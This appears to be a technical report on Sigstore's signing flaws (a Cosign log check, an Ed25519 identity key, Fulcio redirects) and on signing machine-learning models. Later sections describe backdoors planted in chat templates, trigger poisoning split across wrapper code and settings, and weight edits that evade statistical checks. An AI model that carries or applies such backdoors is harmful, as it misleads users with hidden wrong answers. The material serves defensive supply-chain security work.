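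These flaws matter less for detection than the missing comparison in Cosign. A thief who used a discarded key to exploit the flaw in the JavaScript client would still have needed a log entry for the new signature, which the team could have found. Two other timing flaws had narrower effects. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), the Go client didn't compare signing times with the expiry dates of keys that users managed themselves. Cosign could accept a certificate after the authority's own certificate had expired, although Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-24122* says this had no impact on users of the public Sigstore service.

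### A public key that fits every message

On 3 December 2026 Chainguard disclosed the flaw that had let a thief turn a single stolen token into a lasting ability to sign. It involved Ed25519, a widely used signature method. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) explains that Sigstore offers signature methods in fixed packages, each with its own hash function, so that nobody can pair a strong method with a broken hash. The article also warns that offering a choice of methods adds code and routes for attack. In this case the problem was one particular public key, and the package itself was sound.

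An Ed25519 public key is a point on a mathematical curve. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, and multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. A signature has two parts, a point R and a number S. To check one, the software uses the public key A, a standard point B that everyone shares, and a number k, which it gets by hashing R, A and the message together. In outline, the signature is valid if:

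```
S × B = R + k × A
```

The message affects this equation only through k. But one point on the curve, called the identity, behaves like zero. Adding it changes nothing, and multiplying it by any number gives the identity again. If someone registers the identity as their public key, k × A vanishes, and the equation becomes:

```
S × B = R
```

When the public key is the identity element, the message drops out of the signature verification equation. Any R and S that satisfy the remaining equation form a valid signature on every file, and finding them requires no private key. Careful software therefore rejects the identity as a public key, but Sigstore accepted it.

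The universal signature would also pass Fulcio's test that an applicant holds the private key. A thief with the team's token could therefore get a certificate that tied the team's name to the identity point. That certificate would expire after ten minutes like any other, which should have limited any misuse to that period.

The certificate's ten-minute lifetime did not prevent later misuse, because Sigstore relies on a separate timestamp to show when a signature was made. A timestamp authority confirms that time without seeing the file. This is normally enough, since a signature is valid for only one file. Here the same 64-byte signature was valid for every file, so a timestamp issued during those ten minutes would also work for a model that the thief altered a year later. Chainguard stresses that neither the unusual key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own.

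### What the logs would have shown

The oceanographers could have seen the later forgeries if the harbour's software required a Rekor entry matching each file. Every altered model would then have needed a new entry, with its own hash and the team's name, which a monitor could have reported. But Chainguard describes a timestamp and a Rekor entry as alternative ways to prove the time of signing. If the harbour's software accepted a timestamp without a log entry, the thief could have kept signing without adding anything to Rekor.

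In both cases, the team could have found the thief's certificate in the certificate log from the night of the theft, but no further certificate would have appeared there, however many files the thief went on to sign. Sigstore's design suggested that an expired certificate was harmless. A team that noticed the entry might therefore easily have secured its account, dealt with any files from those ten minutes and wrongly considered the incident closed.

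### How Chainguard found the flaw

Chainguard discovered the problem with Harness, its system for testing software with AI models. Harness builds an open-source project inside a small virtual machine without passwords, keys or outside network access. Frontier AI models then probe the running program for weaknesses. If they seem to find one, Harness repeats the attack in a fresh virtual machine to confirm that it works. A human security engineer reviews the result before anyone contacts the project.

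Chainguard says that Harness often finds flaws in a program's dependencies rather than in the program itself. The run that found the Sigstore flaw also produced findings about rattler, a set of tools for installing packages, so rattler was probably the original target. Chainguard reported the Sigstore flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for Go, Rust and Python the same day. The public advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, appeared eleven days later.

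Earlier releases of those clients lack the fix. The harbour would have to upgrade even if Fulcio no longer certified such keys, because a thief who already had a certificate for one could still use it against an old verifier.

Chainguard argues that conventional tools completely miss flaws like this because they examine one code repository at a time. It has an interest in saying so because it sells Harness, but the argument is reasonable for the combination of mistakes. One of those mistakes, accepting the identity as a public key, was much easier to find. Cryptographers have long known that this key is dangerous, and RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust software, describes the same mistake in an unrelated signing library called dcrypt-sign. A simple test that gave Sigstore this key would have shown that something was wrong.

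### Keys from the wrong server

Fulcio had a different kind of flaw, in how it checked people's identities. Cybersecurity Help's *Insufficient verification of data authenticity in Fulcio* (2026) listed the flaw on 27 May, and it later received the number CVE-2026-49478.

According to the project's advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49478*, Fulcio would follow a redirect to a different server when looking up where an identity provider kept its public keys. A malicious or compromised provider could redirect it to an attacker's server, which would direct it to the attacker's keys. Fulcio would store these keys and then accept tokens the attacker had signed.

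Anyone who fully controls an identity provider can already issue tokens for its users, so the flaw gave them little new power to impersonate those users. It would have been more useful to an intruder who could alter the provider's web responses but did not have its signing key. Because Fulcio kept a copy of the false keys, the attack might also have continued for a while after the provider repaired its server.

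An attacker could also use the redirects to make Fulcio send requests to private systems on its own network. The redirects could also cause Fulcio to leak a credential for Kubernetes, the software that manages the servers Fulcio runs on. Fulcio 1.8.6 refuses redirects to a different host and sends the credential only to the exact server it is meant for. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49478* (2026) rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 and lists every earlier version as vulnerable.

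Fulcio had a similar flaw in how it checked server addresses months earlier. Some organisations have thousands of identity providers, one for each group of servers, so Fulcio can approve their addresses by pattern instead of listing each one. OSV's *GHSA-59jp-pj84-45mr* (2026) reports that Fulcio accepted any address that contained an approved one. The project rated the flaw as medium severity because attackers could use it to probe Fulcio's internal network but not read the replies. Version 1.8.5 fixed the flaw by requiring the pattern to match the whole address.

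Unlike the Cosign flaw, the redirect flaw would have left the logs working. Fulcio would have accepted the false token but logged the certificate as usual, so the owner of the name could have found it. If the harbour required a Rekor entry, the owner could have found that too.

### Testing for missing checks

All these programs accepted something they should have rejected. Users who encounter only genuine signatures never notice such a flaw, so developers have to test for it with deliberately bad input. A conformance suite tests many clients with the same bundles, some valid and some with a known defect, and reports any client that wrongly accepts or rejects one. Sigstore's developers maintain such a suite for their clients.

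The table lists a test for each of the main flaws and addresses whether old log entries could show that somebody exploited the flaw before the repair.

| Flaw | Bad input for a test | What a search of old entries could find |
|---|---|---|
| Cosign's missing comparison | A bundle with a genuine log entry for another file | Certificates with no matching signature in Rekor, though some would be harmless |
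| The Ruby client's ignored result | An altered file with the original file's attestation | Nothing, because the attacker adds no entry |
| The Ed25519 key | A certificate for the identity point | Every certificate for that key in the certificate log |
| Fulcio's redirects | An identity provider that redirects to another server | Certificates that their named owners did not request |

A test with a mismatched log entry would have exposed Cosign's fault as soon as the refactored code ran. But test suites check only for defects that somebody has thought of, and dangerous combinations of individually safe features are harder to anticipate, which is why Chainguard's AI models were useful.

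Having several clients helps with some flaws. If the harbour had checked each attestation with a second client as well as the Ruby one, the second would probably have rejected the altered file. A second client would have helped much less with the Ed25519 flaw, which needed fixes in three languages. More clients also mean more code to maintain. The Python and JavaScript developers each had to fix a flaw in how their client handled a log entry's time.

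Searching old entries works best for the Ed25519 flaw, because it doesn't depend on the oceanographers to recognise a false certificate. An honest signer has no use for the identity point, a public key that lets anyone sign anything, so a stranger could search the whole certificate log for it and treat every match as suspect. RustSec similarly advises dcrypt-sign users to audit the keys they have registered and review what those keys authorised.

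If the harbour has kept the bundle for every file it installed, it can also look for past attacks without searching a log, by checking every bundle again with the repaired software. The software will now reject a bundle with someone else's log entry, which would have passed in December 2025.

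## Signing machine-learning models, 2023–2026

Sigstore's designers intended it for software packages, which usually reach users as single files. A machine-learning model is more often a folder. Most of its bulk is weights, the numbers learned in training, often split across several files of many gigabytes each. Smaller files contain settings and sometimes code. Developers download these folders from model hubs, which distribute models as npm and PyPI distribute packages. One hub, Hugging Face, has more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

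### Ways to replace a model

Google (2025) describes how one team trains a large general model, a second adapts it to a particular task (fine-tuning), and a third builds it into an application. The teams often work for different companies and pass the model through a hub. Anyone who controls the hub, or a company's own storage, can alter the model on the way. They might change a few weights, add a backdoor that responds only to certain inputs, or use a file format that runs hidden code when somebody loads the model.

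The harbour could not find such a change by inspecting the finished model. Google compared this kind of inspection to disassembling a compiled program to search for malware, and concluded that inspection could not establish whether someone had planted bad behaviour.

*Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) collects incidents that show how an attacker might gain access. Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face API tokens, which strangers could have used to upload malicious models under other people's names. Some of the hub's maintainers have access to hundreds of models. Insiders are also a risk. In October 2024, news reports said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model. An insider could also release a model in the company's name without permission. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives this as the reason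 for recording model signatures in a log.

### From a proposal to a standard

In October 2023, Google proposed using existing software supply-chain tools for machine-learning models. The proposal treated training as a kind of build, with the training data as a dependency. Developers would sign the finished model with Sigstore and describe its training in an SLSA attestation. Google wanted machine-learning frameworks to sign a model whenever a developer saved it and check the signature whenever someone loaded it. It also wanted model hubs to put a badge on signed models.

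Model-signing 1.0, the first stable version of a tool for signing machine-learning models, came out in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced it for an OpenSSF working group. Staff at Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer wrote the announcement. The tool could sign with Sigstore, a certificate or an ordinary key pair. Google and Sigstore both recommended Sigstore as the default, citing its public log as one reason.

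In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues published the signature format as a standard that other programs could follow (*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). They presented the choice of signing method as a strength, because organisations could adopt OMS without changing how they manage keys. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommended the format in September. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), CoSAI values Sigstore's short-lived certificates because they leave no long-lived key to steal, but it doesn't discuss monitoring a public log. By then the companies involved had agreed on a format for model signatures, but not that outsiders should be able to see them.

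### What an OMS signature contains

Suppose the oceanographers' forecasting model consists of two weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts gauge readings into the units the model works with. The signing tool does the following.

1. It hashes each of the four files.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files.
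4. It signs the statement, and puts the statement and signature together in an envelope.
5. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle, by default in a file called model.sig.

If the team signs with Sigstore, the result looks like this in outline. H1 to H4 stand for the hashes.

```
model.sig (a Sigstore bundle)
  verification material
    certificate with the team's identity
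    Rekor log entry
  envelope
    statement
      config.json              H1
      tokenizer.json           H2
      weights-1.safetensors    H3
      weights-2.safetensors    H4
    signature over the statement
```

If the team had signed each file separately, an attacker could have combined this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, both with genuine signatures, and the model might have misread every gauge. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this kind of mixing as a reason to sign the files as a set. A single hash of the whole folder would also prevent it, but a list of file hashes lets a computer hash several files at once. CoSAI also points out that someone who needs only some of the files can check just those, which helps when a hub offers the same weights in several formats.

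The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format and the team doesn't have to repackage the model. CoSAI considered storing signatures inside the models, but developers would have had to adapt every format, and new ones keep appearing.

### Changing, adding and removing files

To check the model, the harbour runs the same tool and specifies the identity and identity provider it expects. The tool first checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, then hashes the files on the harbour's disk and compares the results with the manifest. The table shows what the tool would report after various kinds of tampering.

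| What the attacker does | What the tool finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one number in weights-2.safetensors | The file's hash is no longer H4 | Fails |
| Adds a file called helper.py | The manifest doesn't list this file | Fails, unless the user has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
| Deletes config.json | The manifest lists a file that is missing | Fails |
| Changes the weights and puts the new hash in the manifest | The signature doesn't fit the altered statement | Fails |
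| Changes the weights and signs a new manifest from another account | Everything matches, but the certificate names the wrong signer | Fails |
| Changes the weights and signs a new manifest with the team's stolen login | Everything matches | Passes |

Red Hat tried the third case on one of IBM's Granite language models. It signed and verified the model, deleted config.json, and verified the model again. The second check failed with the error "Signature mismatch". Sigstore's *Releases* notes that later versions of the tool also report what caused the mismatch.

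Some settings narrow what the signature covers. The tool leaves out files that belong to the version-control program Git, and signers can exclude others. An example in the tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, excludes README.md. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer left out, and the verifier skips them automatically. An attacker could therefore rewrite the README without causing an error. If the oceanographers had used the README to tell users which identity to expect, the attacker could name a different identity there and substitute a model signed under it.

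The option to ignore unsigned files is riskier, because some models include code that a framework runs when it loads them. In its instructions for signing agent skills (folders of instructions and code for AI agents), NVIDIA says strict verification should fail if someone has added a file.

Version 1.0 of the tool also had a fault like those found in other Sigstore clients. After a failed check, its command-line program went on to report that verification had passed and returned the exit code for success. Someone reading the screen might have noticed the contradiction, but an automated system that looked only at the exit code would have installed the altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this.

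### Signatures that leave no public record

A transparency log is meant to expose the case in the last row of the table. Whether the log succeeds depends on which of OMS's signing methods the team normally uses.

| Signing method | What the harbour needs in order to check | Where a thief's signature would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key pair | The team's public key | Nowhere |
| Certificate, self-signed or from a certificate authority | A certificate it trusts | Nowhere |
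| Public Sigstore | The team's identity and identity provider | Sigstore's public logs |
| Private Sigstore | The same, plus the private service's keys | A log that the organisation runs |

All four methods detect an altered file equally well, but they differ when someone steals the means of signing. If the oceanographers sign with an ordinary key, the harbour's software can't require a log entry, because their genuine signatures don't have one. A thief who copies the key can therefore sign files that the software accepts without creating a log entry for the team to find.

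NVIDIA has used a private key to sign every model it has published in its model hub, the NGC Catalog, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In *Model Signature Verification*, NVIDIA tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run a command that checks the signature against the certificate. The instructions do not mention a log. Red Hat explains that with this signing method, the bundle contains only the certificate chain, without a log entry.

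A user can tell the two kinds apart by the command that checks them, shown here in shortened form.

```
Public Sigstore:
  model_signing verify sigstore MODEL --signature FILE
      --identity NAME --identity_provider ADDRESS

Certificate, as on NGC:
  model_signing verify certificate MODEL --signature FILE
      --certificate_chain CERTIFICATE
```

Nothing in NVIDIA's instructions suggests that NGC's signatures are in Rekor, although the signature files end in ".sigstore" and Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists NGC among the adopters of "Sigstore-signed" attestations. The files have that ending because OMS stores every signature in Sigstore's bundle format, whether or not the signer used Sigstore's services.

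NGC's signatures still let customers detect changes made to a model on their own disks or on a website that redistributes it. But a thief with NVIDIA's signing key could sign a model for a single customer, and no outsider could discover it from a log. NVIDIA may keep its own records of what it signs, but these wouldn't include signatures made elsewhere with a copied key. The certificate also comes from NGC's own servers, so an intruder there could replace the model, signature and certificate together and fool any customer who downloaded all three afterwards. Customers who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

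NVIDIA uses a public log for its AICR software and has worked out how to monitor it, but it hasn't explained why it treats its models differently. Part of the reason may be that a company with a well-guarded signing system needs keyless signing less than a volunteer does.

IBM tells users of its Granite models to check that the signer was Granite.Preview@ibm.com and that the identity provider was IBM's own login service. The verification command doesn't specify a private Sigstore service, so the tool uses the public one, and IBM could search Rekor for signatures by anyone who misused that identity. IBM's page gives the address once with capital letters and once without, so a monitor should search for both. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

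### What the log can tell a model's publisher

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells people who sign models to monitor the log for their identity, and says the tool checks the inclusion proof for users. Model publishers therefore need a monitor such as rekor-monitor, as package publishers do.

As with other attestations, an alert may not show which files somebody signed, because newer signing programs send Rekor only a hash of the statement. If the oceanographers keep a copy of every model.sig they create, they can still check each log entry against their copies and treat any entry without a match as suspect.

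A public log does not by itself prevent split-view attacks, although Google says that it makes them impossible, "so any user would get the exact same model". Without witnesses, a dishonest log operator can still show different people different logs. Even with an honest operator, a publisher could sign one model for one customer and another for everyone else, give both the same version number, and log both signatures. An outsider who saw the hashes of the two signed statements in the log could not tell that they were for the same version. Go's checksum database can expose this kind of substitution because it records a name, a version and one hash for each module.

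### Hiding unreleased models in a private log

Companies often want to sign models long before releasing them. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter a model before it is published. But every signature in a public log reveals the signer's identity and the time of signing. If the signer is an automated workflow, its address may include the name of an unannounced project. Competitors could also infer from a run of new entries that a release is near.

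Since version 1.1.0, the model-signing tool has supported private Sigstore services. A company using this option runs its own certificate authority and log, and gives its users a configuration file with the services' addresses and public keys. People outside the company can see the log entries only if it lets them.

A company's security staff can still detect a stolen login through a private log if they monitor it. The log offers much less protection against an insider who helps run it and could present a split view. Outside witnesses could make a split view harder to present without learning anything about the models, because they never read a log's entries.

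Customers lose more when the log is private. The harbour can't search it to see whether the company signed a special version of a model for one customer, and independent researchers can't examine it after an attack. Both have to rely on the company's account of what the log contains.

A company could sign each model after training using a private log, then sign the final version again with public Sigstore on the day of release, when secrecy is no longer needed. CoSAI already sees value in a second signature at publication. Users would have to require the public signature, because otherwise a thief would need only a private one.

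### The case for logging, and the objections

Meiklejohn and colleagues doubt that technology can prevent most attacks on models, because many rely on tricking people or on old, unsolved security problems such as the spread of malware. They therefore argue for using Sigstore to detect attacks, an approach based on Certificate Transparency.

The choice of Sigstore over the alternatives was mostly practical. Hugging Face already lets publishers sign their changes with GPG, which implements PGP signatures, but fewer than 2% of its models use this, and publishers have to manage their own keys. Sigsum has a log but also leaves key management to its users. Notary, a system mainly for signing software containers, also requires users to manage keys and has no log.

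In their plan, the hub could act as the identity provider, since publishers already have to log in to upload a model. It could also sign each model by default during the upload, check the signatures and display the result to users.

Automatic signing by the hub would be convenient, but a thief with one of the leaked Hugging Face tokens could then upload an altered model and get a valid signature in the publisher's name. The publisher could find the signature in the log, but users' software would accept the model in the meantime. If the publisher instead signed from a separate account before uploading, the thief couldn't produce a valid signature with the hub token alone, and users who check signatures would reject the model. The same trade-off appeared with npm's trusted publishing, where a workflow that could publish could also sign.

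Meiklejohn and colleagues also respond to the possible objection that these are not the most urgent problems for open models, and that a solution would be premature while the tools and ecosystem are still changing and would add too much overhead to be practical. They address the concern about overhead with measurements. On timing, they suggest starting with hubs, so that signing doesn't depend on frameworks and other low-level tools that may soon change.

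The answer on cost is convincing. The answer on timing depends on the hubs agreeing to take part, and neither does much to show that signing is urgent. Several of the attacks they list would be just as easy if everyone signed. On Hugging Face, attackers have published models under names similar to those of well-known organisations, and researchers have found more than a hundred models containing malware. Someone who uploads malware from their own account can also sign it. Google suggested in 2023 that signatures would let people trace such models to the culprit, but a signature identifies only an account, which may be a throwaway. Signing helps users who already know which publisher they want, and the log helps publishers whose accounts or keys somebody might steal.

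### The cost of hashing large models

Signing takes about the same time for any model, because it covers only the short statement. Hashing takes longer for larger models, since the computer must read every byte. To speed this up, the tool can split a large file into chunks of one gigabyte, hash them in parallel, and then hash the list of results. For a file with chunks C₁ to Cₙ, the calculation is:

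```
file hash = H( H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ) )
```

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed this method on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory, using SHA-256. The table gives some of their results, each an average of five runs.

| Model | Size (gigabytes) | Time to hash (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.9 |
| gemma-7b | 48 | 1.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 | 157 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 |

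The third model is five to six times the size of the second but took about 90 times as long. The server could keep the smaller models in memory after the first read, but the larger ones did not fit and had to be read from disk each time. The short times in the table may therefore be too low for a model that a user has just copied to disk. The largest model took about 32 minutes.

Getting the certificate, signing and contacting Rekor added about half a second to the hashing time, and verifying a signature added about six milliseconds. Downloading a 48-gigabyte model at one gigabit per second takes more than six minutes, so hashing time is a poor explanation for why so few publishers sign.

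Verification time matters more to organisations that check a model every time they load it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to verify a 100-gigabyte model, and that a company checking dozens of versions a day could spend hours on it. They also warn that an attacker on the machine could alter the model after the processor checks it but before it reaches the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs it. They propose hashing the model on the GPU instead, so that the check happens where the model runs. Part of their design, which would have the hardware certify the check, relies on Intel features that were not yet available.

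*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) divides the model weights in a GPU's memory into small blocks, hashes thousands of them at the same time, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. In tests with SHA-3, a newer hash function, the GPU was up to 269 times as fast as the CPU. With SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions to speed up, the same GPU was 1.1 to 30 times as fast, and a data-centre GPU was up to about 52 times as fast.

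These gains are partly due to a slow baseline, which hashed each model sequentially. Gan and Ghodsi's largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters and about 8.6 gigabytes, took up to 26 seconds to hash this way. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a larger model in under a second on an ordinary server by processing many chunks at once. The comparison is rough because the machines and some of the hash functions differed, but parallel hashing probably accounts for much of the improvement, and the model-signing tool already offers it. Gan and Ghodsi also did not test a model close to the size of today's largest. The better argument for their system is that it checks the weights after they reach the GPU, which closes the gap that Spoczynski and Melara describe.

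### Support on the hubs

CoSAI describes the use of OMS at only one hub, NGC. NGC's pages show a "Signed" badge, and its command-line program lists which versions have signatures. The signing covers NVIDIA's own releases. NVIDIA describes signing the whole catalogue as an eventual goal in a separate document about its security practices.

Even on NGC, customers have to verify signatures themselves. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums but doesn't verify the signature. To do that, the customer has to find the right version, download the signature and certificate separately, and run the verification command. This check is needed to confirm that the signature matches the files on the customer's disk, because a badge shows only that a signature exists.

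Support for model-signing on Hugging Face and Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, began as a proposal. In April 2025, Sigstore suggested that hubs could verify signatures during an upload and sign any model that arrived without one. However, a signature made on arrival can't show whether someone altered the model before the upload. HiddenLayer has mentioned a prototype at Google. The table summarises what each hub has offered or planned.

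| Hub | Signing | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| NGC | NVIDIA signs its own models with a certificate | Users run the tool themselves |
| Hugging Face | Publishers can sign changes with GPG, or add an OMS signature file themselves | Users must run the tool themselves for OMS; a check by the hub was proposed in 2025 |
| Kaggle | Integration with the model-signing tool was proposed in 2025 | A check by the hub was proposed in 2025 |

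Publishers can sign their models without waiting for the hubs. The oceanographers could sign their forecasting model today and upload model.sig with the model's other files. Organisations that use models can also automate the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a program that validates model signatures on servers managed with Kubernetes. Once someone had configured it with the expected signer, the harbour could use it to check the forecasting model without relying on staff to remember the command.

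## What a model signature leaves unchecked

Suppose the oceanographers also release a language model that answers questions about tides, and sign every file. The harbour's staff want to run it on an office computer without enough memory for the full weights, so they download a smaller copy made by a stranger. They can't use the oceanographers' signature to verify this copy, because its weights differ from the signed ones.

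### Compressed copies

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example about 4 instead of 16. The most common format for quantised models is GGUF, which packs the weights, settings and tokenizer into one file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. They explain that the original developers typically release only the full-precision weights and rely on volunteers to make the files that people run.

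A volunteer could sign the compressed copy, but as Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the signature would prove only who made the copy, not that it came faithfully from the signed original. A dishonest volunteer can add a backdoor while compressing the model and still produce a valid signature. To check the copy against the original, somebody has to compress the original again and compare the files, the same way independent auditors check reproducible software builds.

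Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders had enough information to do this. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two without GGUF model weights. For the other 198, they looked for the original weights, the version of the compression program, details of how it was built, and any calibration file. A calibration file records which weights matter most, so the program can preserve them more accurately.

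None of the 198 repositories recorded enough to rebuild its file exactly. By a generous count, 148 made the original weights and any calibration file available, and 19 gave the version of the program that made the file in their descriptions. But none recorded the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings used, and GGUF has no field for them.

Some of the files could be rebuilt, however. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories, all from a publisher that discloses more than most. Using only the published descriptions, they reproduced the weights of one of the eight files. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced the weights of seven bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, and five on an Arm processor.

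One missing setting was the precision of each part of the model. The publisher had kept some parts at higher precision than the 4-bit weights that the label "Q4_K_M" suggests. A rebuilder can read these choices from the finished file, but not from its description.

The other setting was how the program rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some processors can do both operations in one step and round once, while others round after each. With three significant digits, the results can differ like this:

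```
1.23 × 1.01 + 0.0031

Round once:    1.2454                          →  1.25
Round twice:   1.2423 → 1.24,  then  1.2431    →  1.24
```

The program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each one, so a slight difference in rounding can lead it to choose another scale and store different numbers for the whole block. When Liu and Tsai turned off the combined step, both kinds of processor produced identical files in all four formats they compared. The model's predictions were 0.06% worse on a standard measure, which was within the margin of error. A proposal to turn the step off by default in llama.cpp, the main compression program, was still open in September 2026.

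The eighth file came from an older version of the program that adapts itself more closely to the processor, and Liu and Tsai never found the right settings. They also failed to recreate one model's calibration file from the published text it was based on. The numbers in their version differed from the original's by only about 0.005%, but using them changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data. Publishers therefore have to provide the exact calibration file.

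### Why a close match is not enough

If an exact rebuild is so difficult, the harbour might accept a near match. Liu and Tsai found that honest rebuilds usually differ by tiny amounts in a small share of the weights, while random tampering makes larger changes. But someone checking the model without knowing the original settings would have to allow so much variation that about two million altered weights could go unnoticed in a model with 1.5 billion.

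An attacker who picks the weights carefully needs to change far fewer of them. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the numbers that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the change, but an exact comparison would have.

Checking a random sample is no better against small changes. Suppose an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks, and the harbour rebuilds k of them at random. Its chance of finding at least one altered block is approximately:

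```
1 − (1 − m/N)^k
```

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If the attacker has altered 100 of them, the harbour must check about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. It must also download the entire original to confirm that it is rebuilding from the signed weights.

Even an exact match doesn't rule out a malicious original. Liu and Tsai cite earlier research in which attackers prepared a model to behave normally at full precision and misbehave once compressed. An honest volunteer who compressed such a model would unknowingly produce the harmful copy, and every honest rebuild would match it.

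### Templates and wrapper code

A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's messages in the format the model requires. It runs on every request, so an attacker who edits it can add hidden instructions without changing the weights.

Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of eighteen models. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the new lines instructed the model to give subtly wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared, with no measurable change otherwise. Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag the altered files.

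The rebuilding test described above would also miss this attack, because Liu and Tsai compared only the weights and took the template from the published copy. They recommend that whoever compresses a model sign a list of everything that went into it, including the template. The harbour could also compare the template with the one in the oceanographers' signed release. Compression doesn't require changing the template, so a difference would at least need an explanation.

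Most applications surround the model with code, often called a wrapper, that prepares prompts and formats answers. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that splits its trigger between the wrapper and a settings file. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put two codes in the settings file, one calculated from the marker with a secret key and the other a hash of the wrapper. When the application ran, the wrapper recalculated both codes and altered the model's answer if they matched those in the settings file. Someone who inspected only one of the files would have had trouble seeing what the two did together.

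Arif and colleagues ran the attack on fifteen models, using a harmless banner as the alteration. In the main test of five models, the banner appeared in 91% to 100% of answers. When the defender signed the weights but not the wrapper or settings, it appeared in 75% to 82%. The researchers say that the trigger worked every time and that later formatting or filtering removed some of the banners. It isn't clear why signing the weights would reduce the rate, since it leaves the wrapper unchanged, so the drop is weak evidence of protection.

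This version of the attack also needs the secret key on the victim's machine. The published files don't contain the key, so an outsider would have to get it there some other way. Simpler versions without the key also altered the answers, but an inspector could find them by reading a single file.

Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the whole release and verifying it before use blocks the attack "by construction". They base this on the design and did not measure it. The argument holds if the oceanographers sign the release and someone else alters it afterwards. But the attacker they consider is a developer who publishes a complete package and could sign the malicious wrapper too, so the harbour's software must still check that the signature belongs to the oceanographers.

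An OMS signature would normally cover a wrapper or template stored in the model's folder, but developers often copy wrapper code from a demonstration or another repository, and that code needs its own signature. Files can also change after installation, so Arif and colleagues propose hashing the wrapper on every request and comparing the hash with a trusted value. The check added less than 0.5% to response times.

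Few developers seem to check where a model came from. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* traced 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them in the code of more than 5,000 GitHub repositories. The researchers also identified recurring patterns in how Python programs used the flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of the model's origin. Projects that use flagged models may be less careful than most, but they also most need the check.

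### Committing to the training data

A model with a genuine signature may still be dangerous, even if it is an exact copy of the one that was signed. An attacker may have slipped false data, such as gauge readings, into the training set, or a member of the team may have deliberately added a backdoor.

One partial remedy is a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of a dataset without publishing them. The trainer can hash every training example, arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree and publish the root. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the commitment also covers each example's source, licence and earlier processing, so the trainer can't change those details later either.

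With an inclusion proof, the oceanographers could show a neighbouring port that the committed dataset contains its gauge readings.

A non-inclusion proof shows that an example is absent. For this, the trainer sorts the entries by hash before building the tree. Suppose a reading's hash begins with 7c, and the tree contains these two neighbouring entries:

```
position 41    7a…
position 42    7f…
```

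The trainer proves that both entries are in the tree, at adjacent positions. If the reading were in the dataset, its hash would lie between them, so the proof shows that the reading is absent. The oceanographers could use such proofs to show that they had kept the test readings out of the model's training data.

The neighbouring hashes might help an outsider guess other examples in a confidential dataset. The trainer can prevent this by using a secret key to decide each entry's position and mixing a random number into its hash, much as Speranza hides developers' email addresses.

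A non-inclusion proof shows only that an exact copy of a file is absent from the training data. If the trainer adds a space to an article or rounds a gauge reading differently, the hash changes, and the trainer can validly prove that the original version is absent. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on a book would therefore learn little from a proof about one file.

A commitment also doesn't show that the data is good. The false gauge readings would have valid inclusion proofs like all the others, and an investigator would need to know which readings to ask about.

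*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes recording the hashes of datasets in an append-only log before training begins, so that nobody can revise the list afterwards. This would stop a trainer from claiming after a scandal that it had used a cleaner dataset. But a trainer could still log one dataset and train on another, so outsiders also need evidence about the training itself.

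### Recording the training

The simplest evidence of how a model was trained is a signed description. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what it could include, such as the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the training settings and the type of processor. The trainer signs the description through Sigstore and ties it to the hash of the finished model. Readers still have to trust that the description is true, but if it later proves false, the trainer can't deny having made it.

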